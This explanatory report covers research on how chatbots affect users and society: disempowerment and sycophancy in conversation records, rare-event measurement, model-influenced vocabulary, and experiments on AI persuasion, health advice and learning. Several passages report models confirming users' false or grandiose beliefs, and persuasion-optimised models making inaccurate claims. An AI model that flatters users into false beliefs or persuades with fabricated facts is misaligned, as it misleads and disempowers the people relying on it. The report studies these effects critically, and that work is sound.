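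A better model could raise the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential without adding any such conversations. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 50 of them with disempowerment potential and 400 of them complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model prevents 300 of those mistakes, users rate only 700 conversations the next month, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to about 7%. Since people complain about simple mistakes in every topic, the share could rise within topics as well. Sharma and colleagues mention this mechanism and do not attribute the observed increase to any single cause. The data do not show that newer versions of Claude disempower people more.

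#### Higher approval ratings

In the same data, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, for all three forms and across topics. Approval was also above average where users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average where there were signs, often statements of regret, that they had acted against their own values.

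Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who confide in a chatbot for two hours may be easier to please than people who leave after one bad answer. The comparison therefore does not establish that the potential caused users' approval, but it is consistent with the sycophancy experiments, which varied the replies and found the same preference.

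Approval matters because developers often derive the reward signal, the score a model is trained to raise, from human ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one such scoring model on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies. They generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and selected the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common. The scoring model therefore did not reproduce users' apparent preference for disempowering replies, but it did little to filter them out either. The prompts were not typical of real use, and the researchers describe the program that graded the replies for disempowerment as noisy.

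### The arithmetic of rare events

Looking for something rare creates a problem that a larger sample does not solve. Suppose that 0.1% of conversations really contain signs of a crisis. A classifier flags 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of the others (its specificity). Out of 100,000 conversations, it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
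| Signs of a crisis | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No signs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The classifier flags 1.09% of conversations, almost eleven times the true rate, and only 8% of the flags are correct. Ordinary conversations are so common that a 1% error rate among them produces far more false flags than there are real cases.

With known error rates, one can work backwards. The observed rate is the sum of correct and false flags:

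observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, that is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, or 0.1%, as it should be.

The correction only works if the specificity is known very precisely. If the researchers assumed a specificity of 98.95% instead of 99%, they would calculate a true rate of 0.04%, and if they assumed 99.05%, they would get 0.16%. At 98.9%, the formula returns a negative number. Estimating the specificity to within 0.05 percentage points would require labeling about 150,000 ordinary conversations by hand.

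Reading a sample of the flagged conversations takes much less work. If people checked 500 flags and found that 8% were correct, as expected, they could place the true rate between about 0.07% and 0.13%, provided they also knew the sensitivity. But someone would have to read private conversations about crises, which the privacy rules exist to prevent. Developers could sample only from users who have given permission, though those users may differ from the rest.

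The same arithmetic applies to the severe rates that Sharma and colleagues report. About 110,000 conversations passed the first screening. If the larger model had wrongly rated 1% of those as severe for reality distortion, it would have produced about 1,100 false flags, nearly as many as the roughly 1,140 conversations behind the published rate of 0.076%. A check on 50 conversations, many of them chosen because they looked severe, cannot distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. The first screening also missed cases. In a test, it wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe, which would lower the reported rates. The cluster descriptions are detailed enough to make it very likely that severe cases exist, but their frequency is much less certain than the narrow margins of error around the published rates suggest, because those margins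 cover only sampling error. Sharma and colleagues themselves warn against treating their rates as precise.

False flags also hide trends. If the true rate in the example doubled to 0.2%, the share of flagged conversations would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%. A small change in what people talk about could easily cause or hide a rise of that size.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users that month, so those shares amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The company cautioned that small differences in how such rare events are measured can change the estimates a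 great deal.

False flags are a bigger problem when counting users than when counting messages, because each message a user sends is another chance for an error. In July 2025, ChatGPT users sent about 26 messages a week on average. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, a classifier that wrongly flags one message in 20,000 would flag about 0.13% of users each week even if none were in danger.

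Even accurate figures would not show that ChatGPT causes these crises. Some people are suicidal in any given week, with or without a chatbot, and the figures count those who tell ChatGPT about it. The figures would also rise if more people in danger turned to ChatGPT and got useful help. They are mainly useful for showing how many people a change in the model's replies might affect.

### Letting outside researchers in

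Almost all the evidence from conversation records so far comes from developers studying their own products. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude's records: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. Anthropic believes no AI company had previously let outsiders run public, independent studies on its usage data.

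The Stanford group studied how people divide work with Claude and found that in over half of the conversations, users delegated something that affected others or was hard to undo. They did this most often when they wanted professional guidance on subjects like law or money. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly delegate low-stakes tasks. Users set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations. Friction was common and often useful because it made people clarify what they wanted.

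In the Oxford group's early results, users were more positive where Claude was warm and pushed back where it refused or disagreed. A cheerful user may also draw warmer replies, so this doesn't show that warmth improves anyone's mood. Claude also rated both sides of each conversation, and a favourable impression of the exchange could raise both ratings, which would produce a correlation by itself.

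METR examined programming sessions from a period that included the release of a new model. It compared how long tasks took to Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. Its preliminary finding is that newer models save considerably more time than older ones. Claude's estimates correlated with the times developers had needed in an earlier study, which gives some support for using them, but they could still all be too high. Time saved on a task is also only an indirect measure of any effect on jobs.

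#### How independent the studies were

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the agreements let the company review results on only four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. It could not block a finding for being unflattering. Anthropic's staff checked every cluster before handing it over, and removed or redacted 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mainly descriptions of how users got around safeguards. They told the researchers why in each case, and later published the data the three groups had received.

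Those are real concessions, and publishing the data lets others check the groups' conclusions. But Anthropic chose partners it already knew, paid for the runs and made the final decision about what to share. The outside groups controlled the questions but could not verify any of the answers, because they never saw the conversations.

In a privacy audit, specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks to try to identify users from the published clusters. They also had Anthropic's description of the risks and $1,000 in credit for using Claude. They identified no one, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description had kept some of the tool's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially, which will protect privacy better but remove more of the rare uses that open-ended clusters are good at finding.

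#### Errors that the pilot exposed

Claude will answer a question about a conversation even when the conversation contains no basis for an answer. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, the question is about users' attitudes to running, and Claude might group someone who asked for book recommendations with people who dislike running, because reading is sedentary. Similarly, if the question is what went wrong in each conversation and "nothing" is not an option, Claude will find a fault every time, and the totals will make ordinary use look full of problems.

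Cluster descriptions also tend to be too negative. Anthropic built the system partly to catch misuse, so the instructions for writing the descriptions favour describing harmful behaviour clearly. Claude's tendency to point out problems adds to this. Claude can describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without caveats as overconfidence.

The third error came from testing questions on a different dataset, which was meant to prevent the other errors. Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions over weeks. The outside groups could not, because every new set of results needed another privacy review, so they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and Tamkin and colleagues had already found it full of requests for image-generation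 prompts. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all results from one Oxford question because it suspected faulty wording. Chatterji and colleagues also validated their classifiers on WildChat, so their agreement figures may not hold exactly for ChatGPT.

Anthropic now advises researchers to measure how common something is with fixed categories that include a "nothing notable" option, and to use clusters only to learn what each category contains. By that standard, the rates that Sharma and colleagues report are better supported than their descriptions, because each of their scales includes "none". The descriptions came from the kind of clustering that tends to overstate, and the quoted phrases are illustrations written by a model, not users' own words.

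### What lies outside the records

Researchers can also get conversations without a developer's help. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with the OpenAI study, analyses conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It applies OpenAI's categories and one of Anthropic's so that readers can compare the results with the companies' own reports. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) does something similar with the Australian part of WildChat. Researchers can read donated conversations and could in principle interview the donors. But donors are unlikely to be typical users, and they may withhold conversations about sensitive subjects, such as a failing marriage.

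Developers' records also have gaps. The OpenAI study excluded users who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of sharing their data for training, logged-out users, and all deleted conversations. It therefore doesn't cover the teenagers who, according to surveys, have serious conversations with chatbots, and it misses the conversations that adults most wanted to erase.

A company can't see what its users do in another company's products. A user who gets a frank answer from Claude can keep asking other models, such as ChatGPT or one running on her own computer, until one agrees with her. Anthropic's records would then show that Claude disagreed with her, but not that another model agreed. This seems to happen in some form, since some users whose grandiose beliefs Claude confirmed cited replies from other chatbots as further proof.

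Conversation records also don't show what happened after the chat, unless the user came back to report it. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they would have missed some of those reports. One way to measure outcomes is to supplement usage records with surveys and an experiment, as OpenAI and MIT did in their work on emotional use. A developer could also give randomly chosen users a less sycophantic version of the model and compare their later conversations with other users', but it would still learn only what users typed.

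People who never use a chatbot leave no conversation records. If a thousand users ask about a quarrel with a friend, the developer has only the users' accounts of what their friends did wrong.

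## Traces of language models in public writing and speech

Scientific papers, press releases and podcasts are public, so researchers can compare their language before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without asking a developer for data. Researchers can't reliably tell whether a model wrote a particular text. People do barely better than chance at this, and OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy. Estimating the share of model-written text in a large collection is easier, because a jump in a word's frequency across a million papers is informative even if the word proves nothing in any one of them.

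Such a jump in word frequency could mean that people used models, that the style of writing changed, or that people's ideas became more alike. Word counts are good evidence of model use and changes in style, but almost no evidence that ideas became more alike.

### Excess vocabulary

Epidemiologists estimated the death toll of the COVID-19 pandemic by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied the same idea to words. They took 15.1 million English-language abstracts published between 2010 and 2024 from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. For each word, they drew a straight line through the share of abstracts containing it in 2021 and 2022, extended the line to 2024, and subtracted this expected share from the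 observed one. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

If the line correctly predicts how many abstracts would have used "potential" without models, a model must have written or edited at least 5.2% of the abstracts. The true share could be much higher, because many abstracts that a model edited don't add to the gap between predicted and actual use, either because the model did not use the word or because the author would have used it anyway.

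Counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a list raises the lower bound. A list of 291 rarer words gave a gap of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate list of ten common words, including "across", "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. Kobak and colleagues concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024, or about 200,000 papers a year.

The kind of word that increased also suggests that language models were the cause. The words with unusual growth in 2021 were mostly nouns about the pandemic, while those in 2024 were almost all style words, two-thirds of them verbs. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected, and no new disease or research topic would explain that.

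Differences between groups are harder to interpret. The gap was about 5 points for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20 for papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan. Researchers who write in a second language have more reason to ask for help with their English. But native speakers may use models just as often and delete the words that sound odd to them, and the method would then miss their use.

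### The mixture estimate

The gap would give the actual share of model-edited texts if one knew how often such texts contain the word. The observed frequency is a mixture of two frequencies, where α is the share of texts that a model has edited:

observed = (1 − α) × human + α × model

Solving for α gives

α = (observed − human) / (model − human).

Suppose a word appears in 1% of human documents, 11% of model-edited ones, and 3% of a new collection. The estimated share of model-edited documents in the collection is then α = (3 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 20%. The excess-vocabulary method would give only the gap of 2 percentage points between 3% and 1%.

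*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) uses a four-step method that analyzes many words at once to estimate how much of the peer review at AI conferences came from models.

1. They collected reviews from before ChatGPT, then gave a model the same papers and reviewing instructions and had it write reviews of its own.
2. For every adjective, they calculated the share of sentences containing it in each of the two sets.
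3. From these shares they calculated how probable each sentence in the new reviews would be if a person had written it, P, and if a model had, Q. They treated the adjectives as independent of one another.
4. They chose the α that makes the new reviews as a whole most probable, which is the value that maximises the sum of log((1 − α)P + αQ) over all sentences.

"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences, depending on the conference. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and in those whose writers reported low confidence. The paper found no significant sign of model use in reviews for the Nature family of journals.

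In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the method outside science. They analyzed 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 537,413 company press releases, 304 million LinkedIn job postings and 15,919 United Nations press releases. To check the method, they mixed old human texts with model-written ones in known proportions. The estimates were up to 3.3 percentage points too high, and the method found 1.8% model text in complaints that contained none. An error of that size matters little when the estimate is 18% or 24%.

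The check is weaker than it looks, because the researchers wrote the prompts for the model-written texts themselves. Nobody knows how the public prompts chatbots, and the estimate depends heavily on those prompts. If only 5% of the model-edited documents in the example above contained the word, α would be 50% instead of 20%. Two teams applied mixture estimates to computer-science abstracts from early 2024 and arrived at 18% and 35%.

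The baseline for how often humans use a word can also be wrong. A word that is rare in American physics may have been common in Brazilian nursing research long before ChatGPT. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) tests for this by estimating α twice for each combination of country and field, once with a pooled sample of human writing as the baseline and once with human writing from that country and field. It also estimates α for papers from 2021, which should give a value close to zero.

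### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, avoid guessing how models write. They start from the mixture equation and replace the unknown model frequency with 100%, the highest it could be. This gives another lower bound:

α ≥ (observed − human) / (1 − human), with the frequencies written as fractions.

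In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of the biomedical abstracts studied, compared with an expected 33%. The gap of 17 points is itself a lower bound on the share of abstracts edited with a model. Assuming that every model-edited abstract contains the word raises the bound to 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%. The improvement is negligible for a rare word. With a list of words so common that nearly every model-edited abstract contains at least one of them, the assumption is almost correct, and the bound should be close to the true share.

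They applied this to the full text of 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers and estimated that 77% of those from 2025, and 89% of those from December 2025, showed signs of model use. A paper counts even if a model edited only one paragraph. For random 255-word passages from the December papers, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

A simulation recovered the true share to within 2 points, but the researchers knew the human frequencies in the simulation. With real papers, they have to extrapolate those frequencies over three years. Small errors in the expected frequency have large effects when it is close to 100%. Words from the list that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries appeared in 93% of American papers in 2022 and 97% in 2025. Their estimate of 39% for American papers implies that the share containing these words would have risen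 to about 95% without models. If it had stayed at 93%, the same formula would give roughly 57%. The estimate for all papers is less sensitive to such errors. More than 70% of respondents to a publisher's survey in mid-2025 said they used models for writing assistance, which makes a very high figure plausible.

*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports the newest figures, for 2026. The Korean verb for "suggest" appeared in 21.4% of abstracts, against an expected 5.3%. Using a list of 47 words raised the lower bound on the share of abstracts involving language models to 33.0% for that year, compared with 20.6% for 2025 and 7.8% for 2024. The study also shows that a single word can greatly understate model use. When a GPT model wrote the abstracts, its most common marker word appeared in only 47% of them, so the bound from that word could not have exceeded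 47% even if models had written every abstract.

| Texts | Date | What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts (Kobak and colleagues) | 2024 | Abstracts (lower bound) | 13.5% |
| Full biomedical papers (Holzwarth and colleagues) | December 2025 | Papers with model use anywhere | 89% |
| Korean abstracts (*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*) | 2026 | Abstracts (lower bound) | 33.0% |
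| Consumer complaints (Liang and colleagues, 2025) | August 2024 | Sentences | 17.7% |
| Company releases on Newswire (same study) | September 2024 | Sentences | 23.8% |
| UN press releases (same study) | Third quarter of 2024 | Sentences | 13.7% |
| LinkedIn postings by small firms (same study) | October 2023 | Sentences | about 5–10% |

The figures count different things, so the table does not show that biomedical researchers use models five times as much as people who complain about their bank.

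In the complaints, the estimated share rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and then almost stopped growing. Liang and colleagues could not tell whether everyone inclined to use a model was already doing so or newer models had become harder to recognise. In biomedical abstracts, the estimate rose from 31% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, so use had not levelled off there.

### From writing into speech

Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing of whether models have changed people's own language, because speakers have to come up with the words themselves. An author can publish "delve" just by pasting in a model's sentence.

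For *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) collected 22.1 million words from 1,326 episodes of conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology. Half the episodes were from before 2022 and half from after. They tracked 20 words that models overuse and, for comparison, 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve". On a weighted average, the 20 words became about 23% more frequent, while use of the synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3%.

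The results for single words are mixed. Fourteen of the 20 became more common, five of them significantly, including "surpass", "boast" and "align". Six became less common, significantly so for "crucial" and "realm". "Delve" rose by 47%, but only from about 31 uses to 50, too few to rule out chance. "Align" may have risen because guests were talking about aligning AI with human values. The researchers took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast, but the Lex Fridman podcast supplied about a fifth of the words before 2022 and almost a third after it, so some of the change may come from that show's larger share of the sample.

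Anderson and colleagues acknowledge a rival explanation. Many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and models may have learned a trend that would have continued without them. A simple comparison of word use before and after ChatGPT's release cannot distinguish this existing trend from the models' influence.

For *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, whose data now run to April 2026, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) transcribed podcasts and used a classifier to keep the 824,634 episodes that sounded unscripted. To find the words ChatGPT uses more often than people do, they had GPT models revise human texts and compared word frequencies before and after. For each of these words they built a synthetic control, a weighted average of other words whose use had followed the same path in the six years before ChatGPT's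 release. They chose the control words from those that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do, and left out close synonyms because a speaker who says "delve" more often may say "explore" less.

In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" was about 44% above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was around 30% in education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts showed no rise. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 rose in use and 8 fell.

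A steady earlier rise cannot explain the acceleration in the words most characteristic of ChatGPT, since the comparison words had been rising in the same way. The researchers also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, and found no acceleration in these words on average. Something else that began around the end of 2022 could still be responsible, but it would have to increase the use of these words while leaving the rest of the vocabulary mostly unchanged.

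Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers assigned the chatbot one of two synonyms for each thing it described, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The experiment shows that talking with a chatbot can change the words a person uses soon afterwards, though it covers only minutes, and people also pick up words from one another in this way.

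Some of the podcast guests may have picked up the words without using a chatbot, either from colleagues or from articles written with a model. Their speech would then be a spillover from other people's use of models.

If people adopt the words on their own, the excess-vocabulary gap is no longer strictly a lower bound on model use, because some of the extra occurrences come from unaided writers. This seems to matter little so far, since "delves" appeared at 28 times its expected frequency in biomedical abstracts in 2024, while "delve" appeared at less than 1.5 times its expected frequency in speech at about the same time.

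### The retreat from "delve"

Spoken use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then dropped. In the last six months of the podcast data, use was 15% below its synthetic control in science and technology, and 35% below in a sample not selected by subject. Anderson and colleagues counted about 22 uses per million words in PubMed abstracts in 2024 and about 15 in the first quarter of 2025.

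By then, newspapers and social media had made "delve" famous as a sign of ChatGPT, which gave people a reason to avoid it. Newer models also used the word less. Revising scientific abstracts with GPT-3.5 raised the odds of finding "delve" in them about 380-fold, compared with 40-fold for GPT-4o, and GPT-5 uses the word slightly less than human authors do. Since both changes happened at roughly the same time, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

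Either one can make model use seem to fall while it is rising. The word in the earlier example appeared in 1% of human documents and 11% of model-edited ones. Suppose a new model uses it in 2% of documents, and the share of model-edited documents triples from 20% to 60%. The word now appears in 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 2% = 1.6% of documents. A researcher still using the old 11% would calculate α = (1.6 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 6%.

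Any marker can fail in this way once people know about it, because authors can delete it and developers can train models to avoid it. Long lists of markers stay reliable for longer than single words, because few people will think to remove "these" or "within" from their writing. Researchers can also keep looking for new markers, but they can find them only after the words have spread. Some favoured words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed more common in podcasts.

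### Whether ideas have narrowed

Holzwarth and colleagues found that the vocabulary of papers from different countries has become more alike. In 2022, at least one of their marker words appeared in 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 79% of papers from elsewhere. By 2025 the figures were 96% and 95%. This does not show that the papers' ideas have become more alike, since two papers can use the same verbs to report opposite findings. Help with English may even bring ideas into journals that would otherwise have rejected the manuscript.

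The peer-review study by Liang and colleagues comes somewhat closer to measuring content. They compared the meanings of reviews numerically, much as Anthropic's system does to form its clusters, and found that reviews with more estimated model text were more alike. But people used models more when they were short of time or unsure of their judgement, and hurried reviewers probably write generic reviews even without a model, so the correlation does not show that the model caused the similarity.

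An experiment can settle that, at least on a small scale. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people to write a very short story. They randomly assigned each writer to get no help, the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher on novelty and 9.0% higher on usefulness, a measure that included whether the story seemed publishable, and the least creative writers gained most. The stories written with access to AI ideas were also more similar to one another, by roughly a tenth on a measure like the one used for the reviews.

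The ideas were assigned at random, so they caused the similarity. But the experiment tested only one early model, in a rigid set-up where people could not steer it or ask for something stranger. A writer who argues with a chatbot for an hour might produce work that is less like other people's.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether newer and more varied models give more varied ideas. The researchers collected about 26,000 real user requests with many possible good answers and studied more than 70 models. For a smaller set of these requests, they generated 50 replies from each model, using settings that encourage variety. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between replies from the same model was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Replies from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time,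 nearly all of the metaphors compared time to a river or a weaver.

*Artificial Hivemind* provides evidence about model behaviour, but it did not follow what users did with the replies. A thousand people asked for a metaphor about time might well mention rivers too. No comparable measurement shows that the ideas in published writing have narrowed because of models. Mathematical models and experiments in which texts are retold along a chain could test whether a small loss of variety would grow over time. *Artificial Hivemind* does weaken the hope that competition between chatbots will keep ideas varied. If each of Doshi and Hauser's writers had consulted a different company's model, their stories might still have become more similar.

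## Randomised experiments on persuasion, health advice and learning

Doshi and Hauser randomly assigned which writers saw GPT-4's ideas, so they could conclude that those ideas had made the stories more alike. Random assignment balances even unmeasured differences between people, which studies of conversation records and word counts cannot do.

An experiment's result holds only for the situation the researchers set up. Suppose researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot for ten minutes, and the conversation changes their minds about a tax. The experiment doesn't measure uptake (how many people would have such a conversation unpaid). The researchers also won't know whether the change lasts unless someone asks the participants again months later. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if the tax's opponents had their own chatbot, or whether participants go on to convince their families.

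### Political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. A language model tried to persuade each participant of a position on one of 707 political issues, in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The leading models of early 2025 shifted opinion by about 9 to 12 points. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message.

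The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions to find out what makes a model persuasive.

- **Size.** Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5.
- **Training for persuasion.** The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade best, and sent that one. This added 2.3 points for open models. It raised a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.
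- **Personal information.** Telling the model about the participant's views and background added only 0.4 points.
- **Facts.** Instructing the model to argue with facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the participant's moral values did worse than the plain one.

The third result is that the number of checkable claims in a conversation was the best predictor of persuasion. This goes against a common fear that models will persuade by tailoring arguments to each person.

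Those claims were often wrong. An automated checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81% of 466,769 claims accurate. The newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use facts, and training for persuasion also lowered accuracy. False claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, since one model that was told to make information up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of good ones.

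#### Models against expert humans

Whether a campaign gains anything from using a model depends on how well its human staff would have done. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The first three experiments covered ten UK policy questions. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

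| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They were slightly more persuasive afterwards, but the difference could be due to chance.

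The models no longer outperformed the coached debaters when the researchers limited the models to the debaters' message length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, whereas the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. With the limits in place, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

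A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked about Save the Children with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the model raised them by 21.3 pence. A donation is stronger evidence than an answer on a rating scale, though it is easy to give away part of an unexpected £1.

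In September 2026 the researchers asked participants to rate their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who did, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. When participants in the donation experiment got another pound four and a half months later, neither the AI's effect nor the human persuaders' effect was detectable. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but they had no obvious reason to want this result.

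The human persuaders were at a disadvantage because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and they were strangers to the people they were persuading. A friend might do much better. A more important limitation for measuring consequences is that the models in both studies were instructed to persuade. The results therefore show what a campaign could do with a model, but they are much weaker evidence of how ChatGPT affects the politics of someone who asks it to explain a tax.

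Participants also heard only one side of each issue. In a real campaign both sides can use a model, which may cancel out much of the advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could instead pass to the companies that build the models, since they decide which positions a model will argue for.

### Health advice

In health, the difficulty was getting people to take in the information a model could provide. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,298 UK adults. They read medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used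 whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models with simulated users | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group was better than the people using models at naming a condition, with 1.76 times the odds, and the two groups were about equally good at choosing what to do. Comparing the people using models with the models working alone shows how much potential help was lost. Only the comparison with the control group is evidence of whether chatbots leave people better or worse informed than they would be without them.

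In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out information. The opening message lacked important details in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Even when a model suggested a correct condition, users often failed to pick it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions on users' final lists, 39% were correct, so users were barely better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in nearly the same words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

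Other tests would not have predicted these results. On some scenarios, models scored over 80% on matching exam questions while the people using them scored under 20%. Simulated users, played by another language model, had scores on each scenario that were unrelated to people's scores in naming conditions.

The main weakness is that none of the participants were ill. They had only a page of text to draw on when answering follow-up questions, whereas a person with a real headache knows how it feels. Fear may also make real patients more or less careful. Reiter would ideally like such tests to use real patients. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to have more medical knowledge but are unsure whether their users would do better.

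The finding of no difference in choosing an action is also weaker than it seems. With 600 responses per group, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points between one model and the control group, but it could easily have missed a difference of 3 points in either direction.

### Learning

A pupil who gets the right answer from a chatbot may be less able to solve later problems alone. An experiment on learning therefore needs to measure pupils' performance both with and without the model.

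Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, measured how nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey performed during mathematics practice and on a later test. KQED reported that the pupils were in grades 9 to 11 and that the experiment ran over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. After a teacher reviewed earlier material, pupils practised problems with their notes and textbook, then took a test without AI. The researchers randomly chose some classrooms to also have a chatbot during practice. This was either GPT Base, which was much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, whose instructions aimed to protect learning.

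Pupils' practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than with no AI. On the later test, pupils who had practised with GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had no AI. GPT Tutor largely removed this loss but produced no clear gain on the test. Both chatbots would have looked very successful if judged by practice grades alone.

Assigning whole classrooms limits spillovers between pupils, but it provides less independent information than assigning the thousand pupils individually would. All the pupils attended one school and used a model from 2023. They took the test soon after practising, so nobody knows whether the gap lasted until the end of the year.

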